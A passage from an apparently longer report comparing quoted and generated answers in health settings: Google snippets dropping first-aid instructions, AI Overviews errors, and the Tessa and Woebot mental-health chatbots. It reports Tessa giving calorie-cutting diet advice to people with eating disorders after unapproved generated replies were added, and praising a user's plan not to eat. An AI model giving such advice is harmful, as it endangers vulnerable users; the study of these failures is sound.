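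The searches produced 98 items. Birkun and Gautam discarded 66, mainly because they did not address the original question, and removing duplicates from the other 32 left 27 answers. The doctors then turned the 2020 first-aid guidelines of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies into a checklist for each emergency. Working separately, they marked every checklist instruction as complete, partial or absent in each answer and in the page Google had taken it from, then settled disagreements by consensus.

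Six of the 27 answers were about seizures. The table shows how many of the six extracts, and how many of their six source pages, contained some of the instructions in full.

| Instruction | Source pages | Extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services if needed | 6 | 0 |
| Do not force anything between the teeth | 5 | 1 |
| Loosen tight clothing around the neck | 5 | 3 |
| Put soft padding under the head | 4 | 4 |
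| Do not restrain the person | 3 | 1 |
| Check breathing once the seizure has ended | 0 | 0 |

Birkun and Gautam scored each extract alongside its source page, which shows whether an extract's low score came from a poor page or poor selection. None of the six pages had the full instruction to check breathing afterwards, so no choice of passage could have supplied it. All six pages explained when to call emergency services, so the software must have left that out. Every extract included the advice about soft padding, which matters less than either of those instructions.

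Adding up the published counts shows how large each problem is overall. In each row, the number of chances to include an instruction in full is the number of answers times the number of instructions on the checklist. For example, nine answers about bleeding and seven instructions make 63 chances.

| Emergency | Answers | Chances | Full instructions on the pages | Full instructions in the extracts |
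|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 9 | 63 | 30 | 8 |
| Chest pain | 3 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Choking | 5 | 35 | 16 | 0 |
| Not breathing | 4 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Seizure | 6 | 72 | 32 | 14 |
| All | 27 | 224 | 93 (42%) | 25 (11%) |

The pages lacked 131 of the 224 instructions, and extraction lost at least 68 of the remaining 93. In the notation of the first section, s is roughly 93/224 ≈ 0.42 and e is roughly 25/93 ≈ 0.27. If partly correct instructions also count, the pages contained 50% of the instructions and the extracts 20%. The difference between pages and extracts in fully correct instructions was statistically significant for every emergency except chest pain, which had only three answers.

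Some of the loss is unavoidable because a short extract cannot hold everything on a long page. Birkun and Gautam did not test whether a better extract of the same length was possible. But the instruction to call an ambulance takes only a few words, and although 23 of the 27 pages included it in full, only three of the extracts did.

The comparison between extracts and their source pages is also slightly inexact. For a person who is not breathing, two extracts contained at least part of the instruction to begin chest compressions, but only one of the source pages did. An extract cannot contain more than its page, so the doctors probably left sections such as frequently asked questions out of the page scores.

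Birkun and Gautam also found that 18 of the 27 extracts contained instructions that contradicted the guidelines or did not suit an untrained person. Examples included cold packs, baking soda and hot drinks for chest pain. Some of the pages had similar faults. Others gave advice that did not suit the reader, such as applying a tourniquet, which the doctors considered suitable only for people with training.

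All three extracts with a full instruction to call an ambulance gave the American number, 911, although Britain's is 999. One source page gave 111, which is New Zealand's emergency number but in Britain reaches a health line for non-emergencies. These are exact quotations of instructions that are correct in their own countries, but a caller in London could lose time by following them.

### How the question steers the extract

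Birkun and Gautam suggest that Google's software picks the passage that most resembles the question, without analysing the whole page to find the most important instructions. This is an inference, because Google does not disclose its method, but other evidence is consistent with it. Search Engine Journal reported a test by Sarah Presch, a director at the search-marketing company Dragon Metrics. Her search for "link between coffee and hypertension" returned a snippet about caffeine causing spikes in blood pressure, while "no link between coffee and hypertension" returned one about caffeine having no long-term effect. Both snippets came from the same Mayo Clinic article.

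The two statements are compatible, since a short-term rise in blood pressure need not last. The full article includes both, but each snippet shows only the one that agrees with the wording of the search, and a reader might take it as confirmation.

Better sources would help with only part of this. Of the 27 extracts, 16 came from government bodies, charities or academic medical centres, including one from University of Utah Health. Ten came from commercial sites such as Healthline and WebMD, and one from the magazine *Men's Health*. Birkun and Gautam propose that search engines stop extracting first-aid advice from assorted web pages and use a single knowledge base written and approved by experts. That would raise s, and experts could write entries short enough to display whole. But e would stay low if the software still picked fragments by their resemblance to the question.

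### Five ways to mislead with exact words

In the study of 1,600 extractive news summaries described in the first section, Zhang and colleagues sorted the faults they found into five types. *Coreference* is the link between a word such as "he" or "that" and what it refers to. *Discourse* here means the connection between neighbouring statements, often made with a word such as "but" or "however".

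| Type | Example | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference: the word refers to something different in the extract | An article explained that climbers leave rubbish on Everest and "that's why" an expedition would clean it up. The extract put "That's why" directly after the statement that most climbers fail to reach the summit. | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference: the extract has no clear referent for the word | A California regulator penalised the utility PG&E. The next extracted sentence gave customer numbers "according to its website", which could mean the regulator's website. | 247 (15.4%) |
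| Incorrect discourse: a statement attaches to the wrong neighbour | The deaths of 200 climbers ran straight into the words about cleaning up rubbish. | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse: the part that completes the statement is missing | "The Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets" lacked the words "born in the U.S." | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | An extract about a steak-eating contest introduced the football players and wrestlers, then reported a one-sided result and 13 pounds of steak. It left out the 124-pound woman who won. | 79 (4.9%) |

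The percentages add up to more than the overall 30.3% because some summaries had several faults. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make an extract convey something the article does not support, and together they affected at most 5.1% of the summaries. Incomplete coreference and incomplete discourse leave readers to guess, and many will guess correctly. The last type is the most subjective, and Zhang and colleagues counted it only when both checkers saw a problem. If one checker had been enough, the figure would have been 9.3%.

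The Utah seizure list fits best under incorrect discourse. Each item was the second half of a sentence that began with "do not", and without those words it read as an answer to the searcher's question about what to do. Zhang and colleagues looked only for false connections within a summary. A system that answers questions can also create a false connection between the extract and the question, so their typology has to be widened slightly to cover the Utah list.

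### Why the opening sentences did best

The amount of text copied at a time made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues scored each summary from 0 to 5 by how many of the five types it contained.

| Method | Average number of fault types per summary |
|---|---|
| Fragments of sentences that best match a reference summary | 1.04 |
| Whole sentences that best match a reference summary | 0.63 |
| The other 13 programs | 0.13 to 0.58 |
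| First three sentences of the article | 0.05 |

The first three sentences of a news article can be quoted together because they are in order and don't depend on earlier text. A program that collects sentences from the middle may pick up a "he" or "but" that refers to something it left out. However, the first three sentences are a poor choice for most approved text. Journalists put the main facts first, while a hospital guideline may put the dose on page six. An excerpt from such a document should start where the relevant topic starts.

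Automatic checks mostly failed to detect the faults. FactCC, a program for detecting unfaithful summaries, was trained on examples in which every original source sentence counted as faithful. It scores a summary one sentence at a time, so it is unlikely to detect a false connection between two genuine sentences. Summaries made of the first three sentences scored 1.00 on average, and those made of the best-matching whole sentences scored 0.95, despite having more than ten times as many faults. DAE, another program, checks grammatical links between words within a sentence, so it is also unlikely to detect false connections between sentences. ROUGE, a standard measure of summary quality, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference, and the two methods designed to maximise it had the most faults.

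Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each check agreed with the human judgments, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. FactCC scored 0.11, DAE 0.05, and BERTScore, the best existing measure, 0.37. Their own program, ExtEval, scored 0.54. It looks for pronouns without a referent, linking words without the sentence they should connect to, and differences in emotional tone between the summary and the article.

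ExtEval is more useful for flagging possible errors than for ruling them out. Of the 32 cases of incorrect coreference it reported, 28 were real, but people had marked 60, so it missed more than half. A simple program repaired 16 of the 28 by replacing the misleading word with the right name. This repair changes the wording, so a deployer who promises exact quotation would have to put the inserted name in square brackets.

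The 16 programs date from 2004 to 2022. Most ranked sentences using statistical features or small neural networks, and none could reason about a whole document as current language models can. Newer models should leave fewer pronouns without a clear referent, but the SafeLLM tests showed that they still omit information. Those tests did not count dangling pronouns or false connections, so they cannot be used to update the 30.3% figure.

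Zhang and colleagues point out that all five faults can also occur in generated summaries. They cite a study of the same news collection in which about 42% of generated summaries were unfaithful. That study also counted wrong names and wrong actions, which cannot occur inside a copied sentence, and it used old models.

### AI Overviews on health questions

Since May 2024, Google has also placed generated answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. They combine information from several web pages into a short summary with links. A model that reads the whole Utah page could keep the "do not", so a generated answer might have avoided the seizure mistake, but it could also introduce new ones.

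In January 2026, the *Guardian* published an investigation of AI Overviews on health. Tom's Guide recounted in *'We work to make broad improvements'* that a search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for a patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. A person with a worrying result could conclude that nothing was wrong. Another overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this wrong and dangerous, because patients need to keep up their weight to be fit for treatment.

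The pancreatic advice was wrong, whereas the liver answer was misleading in the same way as a bad snippet. Its numbers could all have been correct for somebody, but the model left out the conditions under which they applied, even though it was free to include them.

Google replied that most overviews were accurate and helpful, and that they were about as accurate as featured snippets. According to Storyboard18, Google later removed the overviews for two of the liver questions, although slightly different wordings could still bring one up. In a follow-up investigation into warnings, Google did not dispute that its disclaimer was absent when users first saw medical advice, or that it appeared below the overview in smaller, lighter type, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

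Google published no figures for the comparison with snippets, and the first-aid results show that snippets are a low standard. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) partly checked the comparison in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. In April 2025 they ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care from a New York address. An overview appeared for 84% of the searches and a snippet for 32.5%. Both appeared on 322 result pages, and people compared the two answers.

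| | Overview and snippet, full text | Highlighted parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatch, such as a different condition or level of risk | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Any inconsistency | 32.3% | 40.7% |

One direct contradiction was about eating feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. Mismatched numbers were most common for questions beginning with "when", affecting 57.4% of those pairs.

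Hu and colleagues did not determine which answer was right, but their figures still limit how accurate the two features can be. If the answers contradict each other or give incompatible numbers, at least one of them is wrong. That applies to 1.8% + 18.7% = 20.5% of the pairs. Let a be the error rate of the overviews and f that of the snippets. Then

a + f ≥ 0.205

If the two were equally accurate, as Google maintains, each would be wrong at least 10% of the time on these questions. That minimum is approximate, because reputable sources can give different figures for, say, how long baby acne lasts. It also covers only one topic and dates from nine months before Google's statement. But matching the accuracy of snippets would be little comfort to a pregnant woman if one answer in ten were wrong.

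On other measures, the overviews did slightly better. They addressed every part of the question in 96.6% of cases, against 88.7% for snippets, as one would expect if single passages tend to be incomplete. Some advice to consult a health professional appeared in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which answers need such advice, so the low figures do not directly show how many answers were dangerous. Snippets relied more on shopping and business sites, but social media and online shops, which the researchers rated as having low credibility, supplied a larger share of the leading sources for overviews (17% against 9%).

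Google also seems to hold back some of its weaker answers. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that were in the code of the result pages but not displayed. About 16% of these hidden overviews had little relevance to the question and only 31% agreed with the snippet, compared with 1% and 67% of the visible ones. Such filtering is a form of abstention, although a reader sees only a notice that no overview is available, or nothing at all.

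Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that a later analysis of AI Overviews found one claim in nine had no support in the sources it cited. The analysis measured support rather than accuracy, so unsupported claims may still be true. If an overview contained five claims and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − (8/9)^5 ≈ 45%.

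A featured snippet would score almost perfectly on such a test because its words come straight from the cited page. Even the Utah list would pass if the checker only searched the page for the same words. A deployer who compares the two designs by citation support alone will favour extraction even when the extracts mislead. It would be fairer to ask people who know the subject what a reader would believe after reading each answer.

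### Keeping the conditions attached

Unlike Google, a deployer controls the source text. The easiest remedy is to write approved text so that each line is safe on its own. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the CDC, the American public health agency, repeats the negation within its list of actions to avoid, as in "Don't hold the person down". The warning would survive even if software dropped the heading. This adds four words to a list of four mistakes. A hospital with thousands of pages of existing guidelines would need somebody to find every list that depends on its heading, edit it and have the new version approved.

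Exceptions are harder to fit into a single line. The CDC page also contains the sentence "Seizures don't usually require emergency medical attention." This is true, but the page then lists at least eight circumstances in which to call 911, such as when a seizure lasts longer than five minutes or happens in water. Quoted alone, the sentence could persuade someone not to call for help. A safe quotation would include both lists that accompany the sentence.

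Software can enforce such units if the authors of the text record which lines belong together. In the invented medicine leaflet from the first section, line 1 gives the usual dose and line 2 the lower dose for kidney disease. The record would contain an entry such as "1 requires 2". When the model selects line 1, the program adds line 2 before it displays anything. In the same way, every item in a list can require its heading. The program repeats the step until no required line is missing:

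1. The model selects a set of lines.
2. The program adds every line that a selected line requires.
3. If the added lines require others, the program adds those too.

This guarantees the deployer that some exceptions won't be left out, much as verbatim quoting guarantees the wording, because it does not depend on the model identifying them. It works only for links that somebody has recorded, so a condition in a different document, or one that the writers took for granted, will still be missing. Links can also form chains, so that a question about one dose brings up half a page. That poses the same risk for a hurried reader as the long answers in the NHS tests.

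Showing the whole paragraph or list with the selected words highlighted takes less preparation and lets readers see the context. But people may read only the highlighted words. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, inconsistencies rose from 32.3% to 40.7% when only the highlighted parts counted. Highlighting therefore needs the same care as extraction, and an exception should be highlighted along with its rule.

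Marking cuts with an ellipsis is easy and honest, and it would have kept readers from connecting the dead climbers with the clean-up. But an ellipsis shows only that something is missing, so readers cannot tell whether the missing words were a digression or a "not". An ellipsis above the first item of the Utah list would have helped very little, whereas printing the section's title there would have corrected the extract in three or four words.

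Publishers whose pages end up in other companies' answers have fewer options. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Featured Snippets Go Wrong, Consider Using data-nosnippet* describes a tag that keeps Google from using marked parts of a page in snippets. The advice followed a harmless error in which a Mayo Clinic snippet included the word "Advertisement" from the page. A hospital could put the same tag around a list of dangerous actions, but this would also keep the warnings out of snippets that would have quoted them correctly.

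Most of these devices don't work in spoken answers. A voice assistant cannot highlight a sentence inside a paragraph, and a listener kneeling beside someone having a seizure will not ask to hear the rest of the page. The deployer therefore has to put the negation and the most important exception in the spoken sentence itself, then test whether people who hear it once do the right thing.

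## Mental-health chatbots: scripted replies against generated ones

A deployer that controls its approved text can use *scripted dialogue*, in which people write every reply in advance, clinicians check the replies, and software only chooses among them. Such a chatbot is an extractive system whose approved text is a stock of replies instead of a guideline. Two American chatbots have used this design. Tessa, which was meant to prevent eating disorders, started with a script but later gave users generated diet advice. A randomised trial compared the scripted version of Woebot, a chatbot for low mood and anxiety, with a partly generated version.

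People tell these chatbots about themselves as often as they ask questions, so a reply that looks harmless in the script can still be wrong for the message it follows.

### Tessa's script and its trial

The chatbot Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive to women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The course had an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. An earlier online version had worked better with human moderators, but they spent more than 45 minutes on each participant, too much for a large programme. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team wrote short replies into a platform run by the company X2AI, later renamed Cass. The platform added a keyword-triggered crisis module and an algorithm that sorted users' messages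 into positive, negative and unsure.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because of this algorithm, and Chan and colleagues themselves call the chatbot a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped to select replies and did not write them.

The trial compared 352 women at high risk who used Tessa with 348 on a waiting list. According to *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), concern about weight and shape fell slightly more in the Tessa group, with a difference of 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. At six months, the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13, 95% interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression, anxiety and belief in the thin ideal did not differ between the groups. The psychiatrist Evelyn Attia told The Hospitalist (2022)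 that a waiting-list comparison makes it hard to know how Tessa would do against other kinds of help.

Tessa's designers had screened out women who already had an eating disorder, so nobody had tested the script on them. Yet the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the charity that offered Tessa to the public, agreed that the launch would include people who screened positive for an eating disorder, Fitzsimmons-Craft told The Hospitalist.

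### The diet advice of May 2023

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. That year Cass upgraded its systems and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, Cass's founder Michiel Rauws said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Tessa could then give answers that nobody had written in advance.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder", according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* Tessa said yes and suggested losing 1 to 2 pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. When the psychologist Alexis Conason told Tessa that she hated her body, it gave her advice about healthy weight loss too, KSHB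 reported.

A NEDA vice-president had said that the chatbot "can't go off script", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. She called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then deleted her comments after Maxwell sent screenshots, according to another report in the archive. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

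Maxwell said the advice might sound benign to most people. It was dangerous because of who was asking. A system that could only quote approved text could have given the same answer if that text had included a general page on weight loss. The original design protected users partly because it allowed no new wording, and partly because specialists in eating disorders had chosen the script's content.

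Fitzsimmons-Craft reviewed Maxwell's conversation and concluded that the chatbot seemed to be producing AI-generated ad-libs, WMAR reported. Cass confirms that it had added a generative feature. The parties disagree about who knew of it, and about two earlier incidents:

| Event | Cass's account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Generative feature, 2022 | NEDA's contract covered the change | NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson: Cass never told NEDA, which would not have approved |
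| Message urging "healthy" snacks instead of chips, October 2022 | The line was in the script | Fitzsimmons-Craft: her team did not write it |
| Reply outside NEDA's guidelines, early 2023 | The generative feature wrote it, NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it at once | Thompson: does not know which event this is |

Michigan Public does not quote the contract, so its report does not establish whether NEDA had agreed to the feature. Whichever account is correct, no clinician had approved the diet advice. If Rauws is right about the snack message, the script also contained a bad line that its designers did not know about.

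NEDA's Thompson also said in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) that traffic had surged by 600% as "bad actors" tried to trick Tessa. That may explain some odd replies, but neither Maxwell's question nor Conason's complaint about her body looks like a trick, since people with eating disorders would write such things.

### Safe replies to the wrong message

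The original script also had problems. Over six months, Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 messages from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that users sent messages the script's writers had not foreseen.

One of Tessa's prompts asked users to name a small goal for healthy eating. A user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa's fixed reply began "Take a moment to pat yourself on the back". Another prompt asked when users had felt best about their bodies. One answered "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and the reply praised her for remembering a moment of confidence. A clinician reading the script could reasonably have approved both replies, because they are harmful only after those particular messages. These are selection errors, like those in the Google snippets, but the snippets left out part of a page, whereas Tessa's replies were complete and the script may have contained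 nothing better to select.

Chan and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, so the user who wrote "Don't eat" would now read "Thanks for taking the time to think about this". The new reply no longer praises the plan to stop eating, but it doesn't address it either. They also wrote separate replies for positive, negative and unsure messages. This works only if the software sorts each message correctly, and Tessa once answered "Great!" to "No, sorry" because it had treated the message as a yes.

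Writing more replies soon becomes impractical. If users can react to each prompt in three ways and the script branches every time, six prompts produce 3^6 = 729 possible conversations. Writers can avoid this by merging branches, but then later replies are the same whatever the user said before the merge.

Keyword matching caused a different kind of mismatch. A user promised to let go of negative talk about her body because "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation looped until she wrote "I broke the bot" and never returned. The designers kept the module because it might catch a real crisis.

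Scripted chatbots can also fail when they have no answer to a question. Before NEDA closed its telephone helpline, the volunteer Faith Fischetti asked Tessa some of the helpline's frequent questions and received links that were "completely unrelated", KFF Health News reported. By then Tessa had both a script and a generative feature, so it is unclear which supplied the links.

Careful review improved the script. The reading took the team at most 60 hours over the six months, plus meetings and the time to make changes. They found several minor errors in the last 26,305 user messages. This count reflects their own judgment, since they had no fixed standard for what counted as a problem and did not measure whether reviewers agreed.

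### Woebot with and without generated text

Woebot used a larger script. Its maker, Woebot Health, said that its own writers had written everything the chatbot could display and that its clinicians had reviewed all of this text. The software moved through a complex decision tree, using classifiers to interpret what users typed. An early two-week trial with students, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, found that depression fell significantly among those who used Woebot.

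To find out what generated text would change, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, randomly gave 160 adults one of two versions for two weeks in the autumn of 2023. The participants did not know which they had. In the generative version, a message passed through these steps:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended harm. If it found any, the user was offered helplines, and the message never reached the language model.
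2. A second classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise.
3. The model wrote a reply, under instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice.
4. Software checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words before displaying it. The model's supplier also filtered for harmful content.

| | Scripted (79 people) | With generated text (81 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
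| Bond with the chatbot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that users agreed it had understood | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Average number of sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Average number of exchanges | 342 | 267 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

The two chatbots differed most clearly in how well they understood users. The script misread 80 of 258 problems and the language model 6 of 292, yet users were about equally satisfied. In a Woebot Health preview of the results, Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, suggested a reason. The chatbot asks whether it has understood correctly before going on, and users may experience the question itself as empathy. The question also lets them correct a selection error before the chatbot acts on it. Tessa had no such step when it praised the user who planned not to eat.

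Campellone and colleagues also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. A reply could meet these criteria and still suit the user's message badly. One user wrote only that they were "hungover", and the model answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called this reply undesirable but passed it, and they would presumably have passed Tessa's "pat yourself on the back" too.

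The generative version also relied heavily on scripted replies. Its users had about 21,600 exchanges in all (81 × 267). If each exchange contained one chatbot reply, the model wrote only about 10% of the replies. The trial therefore mainly compares a script with the same kind of script plus some generated passages.

So small a trial cannot rule out rare harm. The 3/n estimate from the hospital tests gives these upper limits for the true failure rate:

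- Per generated reply: 3 / 2,207 ≈ 0.14%
- Per user: 3 / 81 ≈ 3.7%

If a version seriously harmed one user in 100, there would still be about a 44% chance (0.99^81) of no serious harm occurring in a trial with 81 users. The risk to the public could also be higher than in the trial, which excluded people with a suicidal plan or a recent suicide attempt. About a quarter of the users in the generative group sent at least one message that the first classifier flagged, so the model never had to answer the most difficult messages.

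All the researchers worked for Woebot Health. They reported the averages but did not claim that the two versions were equivalent, and they said the trial was too small for firm comparisons. A rough 95% interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from 2.4 points worse to 1.4 points better with generated text. Most features used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is long outdated, and a current model would probably write better replies.

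The trial is also relevant to the complaint that scripts bore people. Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist at Dartmouth College who had worked on Tessa, told Hepburn, the editor of CrisisTalk, that people abandon digital therapy because everybody gets the same content. A figure quoted in support, that only 4% of people who download a mental-health app still use it after 15 days, covers apps of many kinds. In the trial, Woebot's users returned slightly more often to the scripted version, but they may have needed the extra sessions because it misunderstood them more. Two weeks is also too short for most people to tire of a script.

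### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health announced in April 2025 that it would retire its app on 30 June (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy attributed the decision to the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Meeting those requirements had been a problem even when every reply was scripted. Generated replies added a further problem because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on language models.

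The closure shows that a company still had to go through the regulator's process even though its own clinicians had given their approval. It is not evidence that scripts failed users or that generated text harmed them. Joe Braidwood, by contrast, said he closed his AI therapy platform, Yara AI, because he had concluded that such chatbots were too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*).

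### Generated therapy with a person watching

Jacobson's laboratory later developed Therabot, whose replies come from a language model trained further on dialogues selected by experts. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (August 2026) described it as the first generative mental-health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. The trial assigned 106 adults to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that among users, symptoms of depression fell by 51%, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about body image and weight by 19%.

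These percentages measure the fall among users, so they cannot be compared with Tessa's results, which measure the difference from a waiting list. A person monitored every Therabot interaction and stepped in if a reply was harmful or had no basis in evidence, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. The trial therefore supports generated replies under human supervision. Its lead author, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, said that no generative system was ready to work in mental health fully on its own.

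Other researchers have kept to scripts but made them shorter. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a rule-based chatbot with people waiting for eating disorder treatment. A single session leaves less room for the branching that Tessa's writers could not manage.

Some American states passed laws on AI therapy apps in 2025, but developers, policymakers and campaigners told Fortune (2025) that the resulting patchwork did not protect users well enough. The Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, forbids licensed professionals to let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients and requires them to review and approve any treatment recommendation that AI produces. Approving a stock of replies in advance would probably not satisfy such a rule, because no professional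 would have reviewed the choice of reply for a particular client.

### Safer per message, per user or per deployment

Thompson told VentureBeat that "off messaging" made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25 messages. The chance of at least one bad reply rises with the number of messages. If errors are independent, a user who receives 20 messages has about a 2% chance of getting at least one bad reply (1 − 0.999^20). Across 25,000 messages, a bad reply is practically certain, and a few published screenshots were enough to end the service for everyone.

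NEDA also gave a total of 5,289 users, but dividing the 25 messages by that number would be a mistake, because the 25,000 messages probably came only from the week of the surge. Spread across all 5,289 users, they would average fewer than five each, whereas the users in the designers' review sent about 22 each.

Judged message by message, approved replies are safer against content that no clinician would have allowed, such as a calorie target for someone with an eating disorder, because the software can't display a line that isn't in its script. Approval doesn't give similar protection against replies that don't fit what the user said. According to Woebot's figures, misunderstandings were far more common with the script than with the language model.

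The evidence does not show that either design is safer per user. The Woebot trial recorded no serious harm in either group, but it was too small to detect a rare one. It also did not measure how much a badly fitting reply harms a user, which surely differs between someone having a stressful day and someone who has stopped eating.

Across a whole deployment, a script is easier to make safe because its owner can read every possible reply before launch and permanently fix a bad one. If each design failed 1% of 5,000 users, a script might give all 50 people the same bad line, which could be deleted, while a generative model might give them 50 different bad replies, so blocking one would leave the rest. Cass removed the snack message soon after the complaint, and it didn't come back. By Rauws's account, Cass also dealt immediately with the generated reply of early 2023, but the diet advice followed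 within months.

Combining the two approaches may work better than using either alone. In July 2023 Woebot Health reported that it got its best results when language models interpreted users' messages and people wrote the replies. The 2025 trial had no third group to test this combined design. The design could reduce the misreadings, but there would still need to be a suitable reply for the model to choose.

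None of this helps if the vendor can change the software without the deployer noticing. NEDA relied on Cass to keep Tessa to its script, but a deployer can check for itself. It can keep its own copy of the approved replies and compare every outgoing message with them, using a string match like the one for hospital guidelines and allowing for the user's name. The check blocks and reports any message that is not on the list. It would have stopped Tessa's first generated sentence in 2022 from reaching a user.

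## What readers gain and lose when approved text is rewritten

Blocking every sentence that nobody has approved does not help a user who can't follow the approved ones. The worked example in the first section used invented figures, with 75% of lay readers understanding a quotation and 88% understanding a rewrite. Several experiments have tested what people understand, but many more have only asked which text they like.

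### What the Stanford raters preferred

Worledge and colleagues compared their five forms of answer, from extractive to abstractive, at Stanford University in 2024. They first surveyed 200 people, split evenly across four generations. Respondents preferred search engines to language models for high-stakes questions because they could see where the information came from. They preferred language models for lower-stakes research, and valued them for convenience and personalised answers.

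The experiment used 480 questions of four kinds:

- ordinary Google searches
- Google searches with the added request to explain the answer to a third-grader (a child of about eight)
- questions that require combining facts from several documents
- medical questions from consumers, with articles from the health site WebMD as sources

Seven systems answered them. Five produced one form each, all based on the same quotes. The other two were GPT-4 with a Google tool that found citations after the answer was written, and Google's Gemini chatbot, which also added at least some of its citations afterwards. The raters were 31 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

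*Perceived utility* was a rating from 1 to 3 for how well an answer addressed the question, how concise it was and whether its style was suitable. Answers from GPT-4 with the citation tool scored more than 200% higher than the extractive answers, and they scored higher for all four kinds of question. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so this figure probably comes from a rescaled score.

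*Citation coverage*, the share of sentences whose cited sources support every claim, fell by more than half over the same range. It was 43.4% for GPT-4 with the citation tool and 15.0% for Gemini. A sentence without this support may still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the citations.

An answer can be both useful and well cited. The entailed answers, which may shorten the quotes and draw conclusions from them but add nothing else, had about the same perceived utility as Gemini's. Gemini's coverage was 15%, more than 80% lower than that of the entailed answers, so theirs must have been above 75%. The system that produced the entailed answers chose its quotes first and then wrote from them.

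Worledge and colleagues also measured how long people took to decide whether the citations supported a sentence. Paraphrasing a quoted answer added over 40% to the time, and sentences from GPT-4 with the citation tool took up to three times as long as quoted ones. Readers only have to check that a quotation isn't out of context, but if it has been reworded, they also have to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

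The number of citations explains part of the difference in checking time. Cited sentences from GPT-4 with the tool had 3.14 citations on average, compared with 1.19 in quoted answers. But Gemini gave only one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those of the five basic forms. These times are for single sentences, and entailed answers averaged 33 words compared with 57 for quoted ones, so the difference for a whole answer is probably smaller.

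### Why the diabetes answer had to be shortened

One of the medical questions was how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer consisted of nine quotations. Two dealt with how often to test at home, and the rest covered pricking a finger, putting blood on a test strip, recording the result, a laboratory test and a sensor under the skin.

A paraphrase has to convey the same information as its quotes, so it would have kept all of this in different words. Paraphrased answers averaged 60 words, slightly more than quoted ones. The entailed answer could drop the test strip details and merge the rest into four sentences. That is why paraphrased medical answers seemed about as useful as quoted ones, and only entailed answers seemed more useful.

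The reasons for low ratings fit this explanation. Of 129 quoted medical answers, 25 got less than the top rating. Twenty of these were too long, and none had an unsuitable style, presumably because WebMD already writes for the public. For the third-grader questions, unsuitable style was the most common fault, and paraphrasing did help.

Shortening also changed the advice slightly. WebMD's sentence about the sensor began "If you choose this method". In the entailed answer, this description became a suggestion to "consider" the sensor as an alternative. A rater would hardly have noticed the change, and the suggestion is harmless for most people, but it falls outside what a hospital approved if it approved only the description.

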